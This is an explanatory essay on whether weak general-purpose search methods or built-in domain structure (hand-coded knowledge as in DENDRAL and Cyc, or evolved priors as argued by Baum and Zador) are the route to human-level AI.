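# Weak general-purpose search versus domain structure as routes to human-level AI

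## What weak methods and domain structure are

In artificial intelligence, a weak method is a problem-solving procedure that applies to many kinds of task because it assumes little about any of them. Trying every possibility in turn is a simple example. A strong method, such as long division, is efficient on one kind of task because it uses facts specific to that task. Researchers have disagreed since the field's first decade about how much weak methods can achieve. Some argue that a general method would need an infeasible amount of computation to reach human-level performance, so knowledge of the task has to come from elsewhere. Others argue that general methods learn this knowledge once computers and data sets are large enough.

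Much of the vocabulary comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and later worked together at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Candidates and a test

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon described a problem as a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which recognises a solution. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. Search in this sense can be over chess moves, proofs, computer programs or the internal settings of a neural network.

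The weakest method is generate-and-test, which uses only a generator of candidate solutions and a test that checks them. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, a mid-1980s paper by Bennett and Dietterich, gives the example of a combination safe. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, and if the safe is well made, a thief can do no better than try them until the door opens. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct number, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 300 tries.

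The click is a small piece of domain structure, meaning a regularity of the task that lets a solver skip most of the candidates. Newell and Simon argued that intelligence depends on such regularities. If solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, one solver can do better than another only by luck. For a solver to search intelligently, the task must contain some pattern, the solver must be able to detect it, and the generator must change which candidates it produces in response.

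### Three ways to guide a search

Hill climbing needs a measure of partial success. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (written in 1960), Minsky described a closed box with several adjustable inputs and one output number, which the operator wants to make as large as possible. The operator changes each input slightly to see whether the output rises, moves all the inputs a little in the best direction, and repeats this until no small change raises the output. Hill climbing is attractive because the work of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of possible settings grows exponentially.

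Hill climbing can stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. Minsky thought a more serious difficulty was that, on hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the search wanders on flat ground. A well-made safe is the extreme case, because every wrong combination gives the same result. Hill climbing assumes little about a problem, but Bennett and Dietterich state that it is guaranteed to succeed only if the space has a single hill and no level stretches.

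Means-ends analysis chooses actions that reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates it with a journey from an office in Pittsburgh to one in Menlo Park, California. The difference is more than 2,000 miles, and the action that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveller cannot board one yet because they are not at the airport and have no ticket. They treat each obstacle as a smaller problem and tackle it in the same way. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw built this procedure into the General Problem Solver, a program they began in 1957, which kept the problem-solving routine separate from the description of any particular task.

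Heuristic search builds a solution step by step and uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which partial solution to extend next. A standard example is the eight puzzle, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) use to introduce their system in *Soar*. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the space until they reach a given arrangement. One simple heuristic counts the tiles that are out of place and continues from the position with the lowest count. The count can mislead, since the player often has to move a tile out of its correct place temporarily to let another past. A simple hill climber would stop at that point, but a heuristic search that keeps earlier positions in memory can go back and try another branch. Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that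 by 1965 it had become clear the main AI programs all rested on heuristic search.

### Combinatorial explosion

Search needs guidance because the possibilities multiply so quickly. If every position offers *B* choices, and a program examines sequences of *D* choices, the number of sequences is *B* to the power *D*. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves. Looking 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, gives 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining them all would take over 500 years.

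Alpha-beta pruning cuts this down without changing the answer. Suppose a program playing White has found that move A leads to an even game against the best replies. It then examines move B and finds that one of Black's replies wins White's queen for nothing. The program can drop B without examining Black's other replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. If the program applies this reasoning throughout the tree and always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, positions. The same machine would take about 18 seconds.

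Alpha-beta contains nothing specific to chess and works for any game in which two opponents alternate and a program can score the final positions. Laird and colleagues list it among the weak methods. Programs usually use some knowledge of the game to order the moves, because alpha-beta achieves its full saving only when good moves are examined early, and saves nothing with the worst ordering. Pruning roughly doubles the depth that a given amount of work can reach, but it doesn't eliminate the explosion, and searching 24 moves ahead would still take more than a thousand years in the best case. Newell and Simon said that selective generators, too, usually only postpone the explosion unless the problem is very highly structured. They pointed out that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, because grandmasters generate only moves that are likely to matter.

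### What generality costs

In a 1969 article on ill-structured problems, Newell proposed treating every problem-solving method as an improvement on generate-and-test. According to Bennett and Dietterich, he wanted to clarify how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). The idea is that a method gains power by using facts about its task, but those facts restrict it to tasks where they hold.

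The equation 7*x* + 3 = 4*x* + 15 illustrates the trade-off. A generator that proposes whole numbers in order, starting from zero, reaches the answer, 4, on its fifth try. One can instead subtract 4*x* from both sides, subtract 3, and divide by 3, and each step leads towards the answer. This procedure also works when the right-hand side is 4*x* + 5 and the answer is two thirds, which a generator of whole numbers never proposes. But with only a change to the test, the generator can also solve *x*⁵ − *x* = 30, where the answer is 2 and the procedure for linear equations is of no use.

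Bennett and Dietterich describe the gain in power as a transfer of knowledge from the test to the generator. At first the generator produces any candidate, and the test rejects the bad ones. Then the programmer rewrites the generator so that it never produces candidates of a kind that the test would reject. Once all of the test's knowledge has moved into the generator, as in the algebra, no test remains. They found the same pattern in DENDRAL, an expert system for identifying chemical structures, and traced its strength to knowledge that its builders had moved into the generator.

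Bennett and Dietterich also tried to derive the weak methods themselves in this way, and succeeded with heuristic search but not with hill climbing. Hill climbing relies on the fact that a point better than all its neighbours is the best point overall. This fact concerns the relation between the generator and the test rather than either one alone, and someone has to restate the problem before the method can use it. They also concluded that generality depends partly on how a generator is built. One that extends partial solutions step by step can use many different kinds of knowledge, while one that produces complete answers at random can use very little. More general methods therefore tend to be less efficient, but this trade-off can be improved, and they hoped that a theory of methods might lead to some that were both general and efficient.

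*A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) proposes that the weak methods are a single scheme that searches differently depending on what it is told about the task. In the paper's implementation, a core program contains the basic machinery of search, and small sets of if-then rules express preferences about what to do next. On the eight puzzle, the legal moves and the goal alone produce blind search. Adding a rule that prefers better-scoring positions produces hill climbing. Adding instead a rule that prefers moves which remove a particular difference from the goal produces means-ends analysis. Soar, the larger system that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom built on these ideas, ran essentially all the familiar weak methods. When its rules determined the correct step every time, it carried out a routine procedure without searching.

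On this account, weak and strong methods lie on one scale, and a method's position depends on how much task knowledge it uses. The demonstrations were modest, covering mostly small puzzles, plus partial versions of a few expert systems. Bennett and Dietterich objected that the scheme merges pieces of knowledge but does not produce them, so people still have to write the rules that turn a weak solver into a powerful one. Laird and Newell conceded that the automatic merging must fail once task knowledge becomes complex enough, and that they did not know how complex that was.

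### Learning as search

Search can also move from one space to another. Newell and Simon's example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the removed corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. This proof makes it unnecessary to search through arrangements, but somebody still had to think of using the colours. Newell and Simon suspected that this was also a search, among ways of representing the problem.

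Machine learning moves the search in a similar way. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, and training changes them. Each complete setting of the weights is a candidate, and the test is how large an error the network makes on a set of examples. Generate-and-test would be hopeless here because a network with a billion weights, each limited to two values, has about 10 to the power 300 million possible settings.

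Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a network, is a form of hill climbing that minimizes error instead of maximizing a score. It works out which small change in each weight would reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly and repeats. Minsky's operator had to test each input separately, whereas calculus gives the slopes for all the weights at once, with about as much computation as running the network a few times. The procedure is general because it is the same for images, speech or text, but it is not blind, because every step uses information about which way the error falls.

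Minsky doubted that hill climbing or any other single mechanism could produce an efficient and general problem-solver, because in the hard problems of his day he saw that small changes often left performance unchanged. How far this objection applies to a neural network depends on whether its designers can arrange the task so that small changes in the weights produce small, informative changes in the error.

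Learning also changes the tradeoff between generality and power. The training method can stay general while the network it produces becomes efficient at particular tasks. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, the machine moves knowledge from the test into the generator, which a programmer previously did. Training for this efficiency requires computation and data.

### Where structure comes from, and three separate claims

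A system can get domain structure in four ways. People can write it in by hand, as rules, features or procedures. They can also build it into the architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. Evolution can supply structure, as it did for animals; Newell and Simon credited part of the human advantage in perception to special-purpose structure built into the eye and ear. Finally, a learner can extract structure from data. These routes often mix, because people choose the architectures and collect the data, and a large body of human writing already contains much that people have worked out about the world.

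Arguments about weak methods often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that blind search is infeasible. Minsky estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess, and said that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, working in parallel, would take impossibly long to search chess. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, but it does not automatically extend to every search that uses little knowledge, as the arithmetic of alpha-beta shows. In 1975 Newell and Simon judged brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess, though they granted that nothing in theory ruled it out.

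A second claim, that people must build the structure in, does not follow from the fact that blind search is infeasible. That fact shows only that a solver needs structure from some source. Minsky concluded from his figures that a machine must use both whatever its designers know in advance and the results it obtains along the way. Newell and Simon likewise allowed that a system might either remember information or extract it afresh, and held that in both cases the information ultimately comes from the task.

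The remaining claim is that a general learner can find the structure with feasible compute, meaning a number of arithmetic operations within a few powers of ten of the largest training runs so far. If this is true of human-level ability, people do not have to build the structure in, though blind search remains hopeless. If it is false, hand-coding may still not work, for instance because the necessary structure took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce and no one knows how to write it down. A proof that some learner would eventually find the structure would not establish the claim, because it would not show that feasible compute is enough.

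## The view that hand-coded knowledge must do the work

The case for hand-coding domain structure grew out of disappointment with general methods. The General Problem Solver could handle puzzles and short proofs in logic, but Newell, Shaw and Simon never got it to work on problems of practical size. In 1973 James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed AI for the UK's Science Research Council. He blamed much of the field's poor record on the combinatorial explosion, which caused programs that had worked on toy problems to fail on larger ones.

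Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Douglas Lenat, who ran a large AI project in Austin, Texas, thought those programs had failed because they knew too little. Their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space.

### The Knowledge Principle

Their Knowledge Principle holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because it has specific knowledge about that task, such as facts, methods and rules of thumb. They accepted that this knowledge is often the stored result of an earlier search, but they thought only a small part of it could be generalised across fields without losing most of its power. A program that kept only the general methods would have to repeat lengthy searches whose results it could easily have stored, whereas people know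 about electricity without repeating Benjamin Franklin's kite experiment.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also doubted that AI required an undiscovered reasoning procedure. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that a strategy for choosing among them was one more piece of knowledge that a standard program could apply.

They describe performance as rising with knowledge along a curve with three thresholds. Below the well-formedness threshold, a system lacks the knowledge even to state the problem properly. Between that and the competence threshold, where the system performs like an ordinary practitioner, each added piece of knowledge improves performance more than the last. Further knowledge mostly helps with rare cases, and the gains shrink as the system approaches the total expert threshold, where it can handle almost all of them.

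They estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to become competent with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, and that about as many again would take it much of the way to total expertise. Experts have seldom written these rules down, so the builders run an incomplete program, have an expert correct its mistakes, and turn each correction into a new rule. If a thousand rules can replace a search through millions of candidates, this is an efficient way to improve performance.

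### Forty-three million molecules

Their main example was DENDRAL, the chemical expert system that Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed at Stanford with Bruce Buchanan and Carl Djerassi. DENDRAL uses a compound's chemical formula and measurements of a sample to work out how the atoms are joined. Some measurements come from a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules up and weighs the fragments. Others come from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and reflect the surroundings of individual atoms.

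Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many structures remained possible for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N as the program used more knowledge. The last column below converts each reduction into bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates.

| Knowledge added | Structures remaining | Reduction in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | (start) |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
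| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | 20.0 |

The total reduction is about 25 bits, and the NMR rules account for 20 of them. Their share depends partly on their position in the table, because the last step is credited with all of the remaining reduction. If the same rules had been applied first, the mass spectrum might have reduced the candidates little further.

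Unlike the valence rules, which constrain every molecule, the NMR rules are useless without a measurement of the actual sample. The measurement carries the information that separates this structure from a million others, and the chemists' rules let the program interpret it, so the 20 bits come from both knowledge and data.

Lenat and Feigenbaum noticed the obvious reply that anyone who wanted to speed up a blind search 43 million times could wait until about 1995 and use a machine with 43 million processors. The reply works for this molecule, since a single computer that checked 100,000 structures a second would finish in about seven minutes. It would still need some chemistry to predict the measurements each structure would produce, so that it could reject the wrong ones. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, fast hardware makes it practical to leave the knowledge in the test rather than move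 it into the generator.

The reply fails when the problem can keep growing. If each additional step doubles the number of candidates, a machine that is 43 million times faster can handle only 25 more steps in the same time. In chess, with 35 moves available in each position, a full search on that machine can look about five moves further ahead. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that parallel hardware only divides the work by a constant, while knowledge may slow the exponential growth. If a player's knowledge leaves three moves worth considering in each position, looking 12 moves ahead involves 531,441 sequences, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁸ for all legal moves, and the advantage grows with every further move.

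Supporters of hand-coded knowledge cited the DENDRAL figures as evidence that knowledge slows the growth of the search as molecules get larger, but figures for a single formula can't establish this. The mass-spectrum rules removed about 91% of the structures that remained at that stage. If they remove the same share for molecules of every size, they only divide the work by a constant and don't slow its growth. Testing the claim would require the same counts for molecules of several sizes.

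Lenat and Feigenbaum made an exception for tasks that require a fixed level of performance. One of their examples was beating all humans at chess, where they accepted that a large enough speed-up could solve the problem without their principle.

### Why the machine could not learn it

The Knowledge Principle leaves open who has to supply the knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, fully agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Even DENDRAL had a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, which searched for rules about how molecules break apart and found some useful to working chemists for one small group of steroids.

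Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that people must write the knowledge by hand because a learner who knows little learns slowly. Their evidence came mostly from two of Lenat's own programs. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, which it used to look for interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects before it stopped making much progress. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that Eurisko lacked the huge stock of ordinary knowledge that people use when they learn something new.

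Eurisko's failure is weak evidence about learning in general. It shows that one kind of learner stopped making new discoveries at a very small scale. A present-day laptop can probably do several thousand hours of an early-1980s machine's work in under an hour. Eurisko also learned by rewriting symbolic rules and had no large body of data to learn from. More computing time might not have made that design succeed, but a different learner with far more data could behave differently.

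Lenat and Feigenbaum addressed an apparent counterexample, human infants, who learn a great deal but seem to start with nothing. They replied that evolution has given infants brains suited to learning the facts worth learning, and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion. They left open what happens during infancy. They argued that a machine without that inheritance would need people to write its first large body of knowledge one piece at a time. It could then learn faster by reading, and eventually by doing its own research.

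### Expert systems and their limits

The programme succeeded on some narrow tasks. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion through its rules to check whether the facts supported it. John McDermott's R1 chose and arranged the components of computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. R1 worked forwards, applying whichever rules fitted the facts so far. The company used R1 from 1981. It saved $40 million a year, according to *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a history of Lenat's later work.

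Lenat and Feigenbaum stressed that expert systems such as MYCIN and R1 used simple reasoning procedures. If these systems could do specialist work with little more than exhaustive rule-following, they argued, the systems' power had to come from the rules. By 1987 the pair could cite over a thousand profitable expert systems.

These successes are good evidence for the Knowledge Principle on tasks of this kind. But engineers chose tasks for which experts could state usable rules, so we can't infer from them how much of human ability can be captured in such rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves listed several areas where their approach might not apply or might do harm, including perception, movement and tasks that depend on a lot of common sense.

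An expert system could fail absurdly outside its specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They also described a factory scheduler whose milling machine has an accidental hole in its base plate. Most people would realise that the machine could still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The scheduler cannot infer this because it treats the machine as a single unit.

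The simplifications that made expert systems efficient also caused what researchers called their brittleness. Builders asked experts for their shortcuts and left out everything the shortcuts made unnecessary. Each program therefore described its own simplified world, and joining hundreds of these programs did not produce a broader intelligence.

Collecting the rules was also slow. Mark Stefik and Peter Friedland spent two years learning molecular biology before they wrote Molgen, a program for that field. Much of this work has to be repeated for each new field. AI companies still hire specialists for their expertise, but the specialists write training data, and a general learner extracts any rules it uses from that data.

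### Writing down common sense

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to remedy brittleness by adding more knowledge. They argued in their Breadth Hypothesis that intelligent performance often requires a problem-solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw an analogy with a distant subject. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit fault can compare it to a leak in a water pipe, or try switching the device off and on. Readers likewise need to know about boxes, ink and the sizes of things to tell that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen".

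Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this knowledge. His team went through an encyclopaedia and wrote down, in a formal language, what each sentence stated and what its author assumed readers already knew. Lenat (1995) gave examples of the result: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table.

The 1987 paper estimated that people share about a million concepts, and supported this with three rough calculations. Thirty thousand encyclopaedia articles with 30 concepts each give 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Minsky assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour between birth and adulthood, which gives about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. The agreement is weak support for the estimate, because all three results depend on how finely one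 divides knowledge into items. Counts of neurons and synapses gave much larger figures, but Lenat and Feigenbaum set these aside because nobody knew how neurons and synapses store memories.

They thought a system would need 20 to 50% of the million concepts, and expected the hand-coding to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming and the evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis strong, but claimed only a moderate basis for this plan.

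Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected to the whole approach in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, his 1991 review of an expanded version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He argued that they had moved from broad intuitions to engineering details without an adequate theory of representation. He also argued that what a system's symbols mean depends partly on how the system uses them and takes part in the world. If he was right, a machine holding a million correct statements might be an excellent reference work and still not understand them.

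### What became of Cyc

Lenat's progress report, *CYC*, put the project's first eleven years of work at a person-century. The system had about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms, and had inferred millions more. If these concepts are comparable to those in the 1987 estimate, the team had covered about a tenth of that total, still below the range the plan required.

The project continued for decades at the company Cycorp. Liu estimates that Cyc eventually contained 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. That is ten times the labour in the 1987 plan and four times the money, before adjusting for inflation. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon be able to learn by reading on its own, but Liu found no sign that it ever did. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, has since argued that building in human knowledge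 generally helps at first, but that the gains then level off.

Cyc also had to search its own knowledge. A million entries form about a trillion pairs, and Cyc might try to draw a one-step conclusion from any of them. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledged that a general inference program runs much too slowly if its logical language is rich enough to express anything people can say in English. Cyc's engineers responded by writing specialised inference programs, each efficient on certain kinds of question, and by Liu's account they ended up with over 1,100. They switched off the most general one in 2010 after finding that the system ran faster without it. Using the facts turned out to require a great deal more hand-written structure, although the project was originally planned on the assumption that missing facts were the bottleneck and reasoning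 was largely solved.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system for the Cleveland Clinic that helps doctors find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and it was meant to return candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat later said that the clinic's project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in its knowledge base. This figure is the best evidence that the broad knowledge was reusable, but it comes from Cyc's developer and doesn't show that a conventional medical database with a few specialised rules would have done worse.

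Outsiders had little else to judge Cyc by. Liu found no results for it on public benchmarks. He quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, who complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which also favours explicit reasoning, suggests that Cyc's reception may have been lukewarm because the system is closed.

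The forecast that enough hand-written knowledge would start self-sustaining learning has failed. The case against the Breadth Hypothesis is much weaker. A system may well need broad knowledge to cope with unfamiliar situations, and large language models, which learn from a very wide variety of text, are consistent with that. But these models are evidence against the claim that people must first write that knowledge down as explicit rules.

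Defenders of explicit knowledge now put more weight on reliability. Lenat and Marcus argued that language models produce plausible answers without any guarantee that they are correct. They reported that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. A system like Cyc can show each step of its argument and the source of each premise, though even a valid proof is only as reliable as the assertions people entered. Lenat and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. The errors they collected in 2023 are weak evidence about later models, but their argument about checking answers doesn't depend on them, because a language model's correct answer still doesn't come with a proof.

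In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) call for a new, open collection of curated knowledge. They consider it unsettled how far a system can get without Cyc's kind of common sense, and cite a survey in which 61.8% of AI researchers thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The survey measures opinion, and they also acknowledge great progress on many of Cyc's original uses, including translation and understanding speech, much of it through neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts. Their strongest examples are tasks such as calculating income tax, where the rules are already available and mistakes have serious consequences. They also want the new collection to serve as training data for machine learning.

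## The view that learning needs structure of the kind evolution supplied

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that evolution gives infants a head start, and that people could give machines a comparable one by writing down what they know. Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, agreed that evolution gives infants a head start, but argued in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* that evolution supplied a program rather than a stock of facts, and that no team of programmers could write it.

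### A short program for a large world

Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, defined understanding a subject as the ability to quickly produce programs for new problems in it. "Program" is used broadly here, so someone who works out how to get a sofa through a narrow doorway has written one.

He traced this ability to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Zador (2019) illustrates the principle in *A critique of pure learning* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line fits these numbers and predicts 10. A formula with five adjustable numbers fits them equally well but can predict 42 or any other number, because it has enough freedom to match the examples without capturing the pattern behind them.

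Baum applied the same reasoning to the genome. A program that is very short compared with the range of situations it handles cannot store a separate answer for each one. It must exploit regularities of the world, so it will probably also handle new situations. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes, and Palermo (2020) reports in *Book Review* that Baum estimated its effective content may be only about 10 megabytes.

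A short program is not necessarily useful. Hsu (2009) points out in *Eric Baum* that the basic laws of particle physics fit on a single sheet of paper but are little help in designing a jet aircraft. As well as being short, the evolved program must reach its answers quickly with limited memory. Hsu could not tell exactly how Baum's theory expressed the limits on time and memory.

Baum used the growth of a limb to show how a short program can produce something complicated. The genes specify the bones concisely, and the other tissues adjust to them. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there, nerves find the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. Because each tissue carries out a small search, the genome doesn't have to describe the result, and the other tissues can adjust to a mutation that lengthens a bone. If the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels were each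 specified separately, as an engineer might do, the same mutation would be useless without matching changes to everything else.

This way of coding also made evolution more efficient. If evolution had tried every program in order of length, each additional bit would have doubled the work. Baum thought that even evolution's many trials could have covered only programs of up to about 100 bits, while he put the program in human DNA at 80 million bits. Evolution improved on blind search by hill climbing, and then by discovering genes that act as meaningful units. One gene, *ey*, amounts to the instruction "build an eye here". Once such units exist, a single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings, which is at least a working variation. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, evolution had moved knowledge into the generator.

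Baum held that the genome guides learning. On his account, a child learning to talk mostly attaches labels to computational modules that the genes already favour, and building the modules is the harder part. He pointed out that a 40-year-old can still learn to ride a bicycle or go to medical school, but cannot pick up a language as effortlessly as a child does. Groups of children can also create a full language from the pidgin their parents speak. This is good evidence that people have some special provision for language, but much weaker evidence that the concepts behind the words are innate.

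### Why Baum called both routes hopeless

One way to obtain such a program would be to repeat evolution inside a computer. Baum called this hopeless because, by an estimate he cited, evolution had run through some 10⁴⁴ creatures, and the computer would also have to simulate the world each one interacted with. He was also suspicious of other automatic methods and wanted to know what would force their solutions to stay compact, since a learner that can add knowledge freely will memorise its examples.

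Baum thought that writing the program of the mind by hand was equally hopeless, partly because finding compact programs is NP-hard. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A method counts as fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Baum argued that people are no more likely to write the program by hand than to solve a huge problem of this kind by hand.

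NP-hardness can't by itself rule out hand-coding. It describes the worst case, and it applies just as much to evolution, which succeeded by finding a good program rather than the shortest one. Baum's argument therefore depends largely on his practical reasons. The mind seems to contain a large number of ingenious modules, and he expected that working out each one would take at least the effort of a doctoral thesis. People can't learn how the modules work by introspection. He also cited Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, an unusually well-made program that understood English sentences about toy blocks, and later co-wrote a book explaining why nobody could craft a program that understands.

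### People choose the problems and machines find the programs

Baum's own proposal relies on what people know about their own concepts. He believed that people can name a concept, explain when it is useful and give examples of it, even though they can't describe the computation behind it. Similarly, someone can use Microsoft Word without knowing its code, because they know what it is for and when to open it.

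He therefore proposed a design tool in which a person defines a concept and supplies examples, and the machine searches for a small program that computes it. The program becomes a single instruction that people and later searches can use in other programs. If the search fails, the person defines simpler concepts that might help before trying again.

Testing each part of a program separately shrinks the search, just as a thief can open a safe faster if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Baum thought the search would become manageable if people could divide a program into about half a dozen tasks, each needing only a handful of existing building blocks. They would have to know where to divide the problem, and that knowledge is the domain structure they contribute.

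*Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004), a critical review of Baum's book, describes an experiment that shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. The task was to stack coloured blocks to match a given column, moving one block at a time. Baum first bred whole programs over millions of generations, but nothing intelligent emerged. He then created 1,000 simple agents that bid simulated money for the right to make the next move, with a large payment for whichever agent completed the column. After a few hundred thousand training examples, the agents could solve problems with hundreds of blocks.

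Baum admitted helping the agents by giving them a function that counted the blocks already in place. When he tried the method on Rubik's cube without a comparable function, the results were unimpressive. This fits his view that a little human guidance can make a search manageable, but the two puzzles differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the function contributed. The larger proposal had even less support, because in 2008 the tool was still a plan and Baum had experimented only with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

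### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, reached a related conclusion by studying how much animals can do before they have had time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Each species of deer mouse digs burrows of a characteristic length and shape, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

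These abilities have to pass from parent to offspring through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador calculated that it takes about 37 bits to name one neuron out of 10¹¹, so specifying 10¹⁴ connections would require about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 600,000 times too few. It must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size.

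Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful. Rules that must fit into a small space have to be fairly generic, so they are more likely to work in new circumstances. Baum values short programs for the same reason. On this view, the genome acts as a compressed prior, a set of expectations that an animal has before any experience, and learning supplies the details. Young rats, for example, begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each map has to be learned.

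Zador was more optimistic than Baum about automatic methods. He suggested that training a neural network takes the place of both evolution and individual learning, and might be called "supervised evolution". If so, a network's need for far more examples than a child doesn't show that it learns badly, because the child inherits much of what the network has to learn. Zador added that the artificial process may be much faster than the natural one. He also thought that engineers could copy some of evolution's results by studying how brains are wired, as they had done with convolutional networks.

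In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense. He recommended mouse-level intelligence as the next goal, with human intelligence perhaps a small step beyond it. Contrary to his expectation, language models have since become fluent and often reason well without first acquiring anything like the abilities of a mouse.

### Tests with artificial genomes

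Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small neural network to represent the genome and a large one to represent the brain. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, restarted the large network from this approximation, and repeated the cycle.

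On handwritten digits, a genome 322 times smaller than the network it produced gave 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. On small colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

To the researchers' surprise, the networks that started from a compressed genome did not learn any faster than ordinary networks. They began at a higher level and then improved along the same curve. Moving a genome to a new task gave mixed results. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images. But when the researchers used the photograph genome to set only the first layer of a network for reading house numbers, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the uncompressed layer.

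The most striking benefit appeared in a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, while compressed networks made it run normally and adapted more quickly when gravity was increased by 50%.

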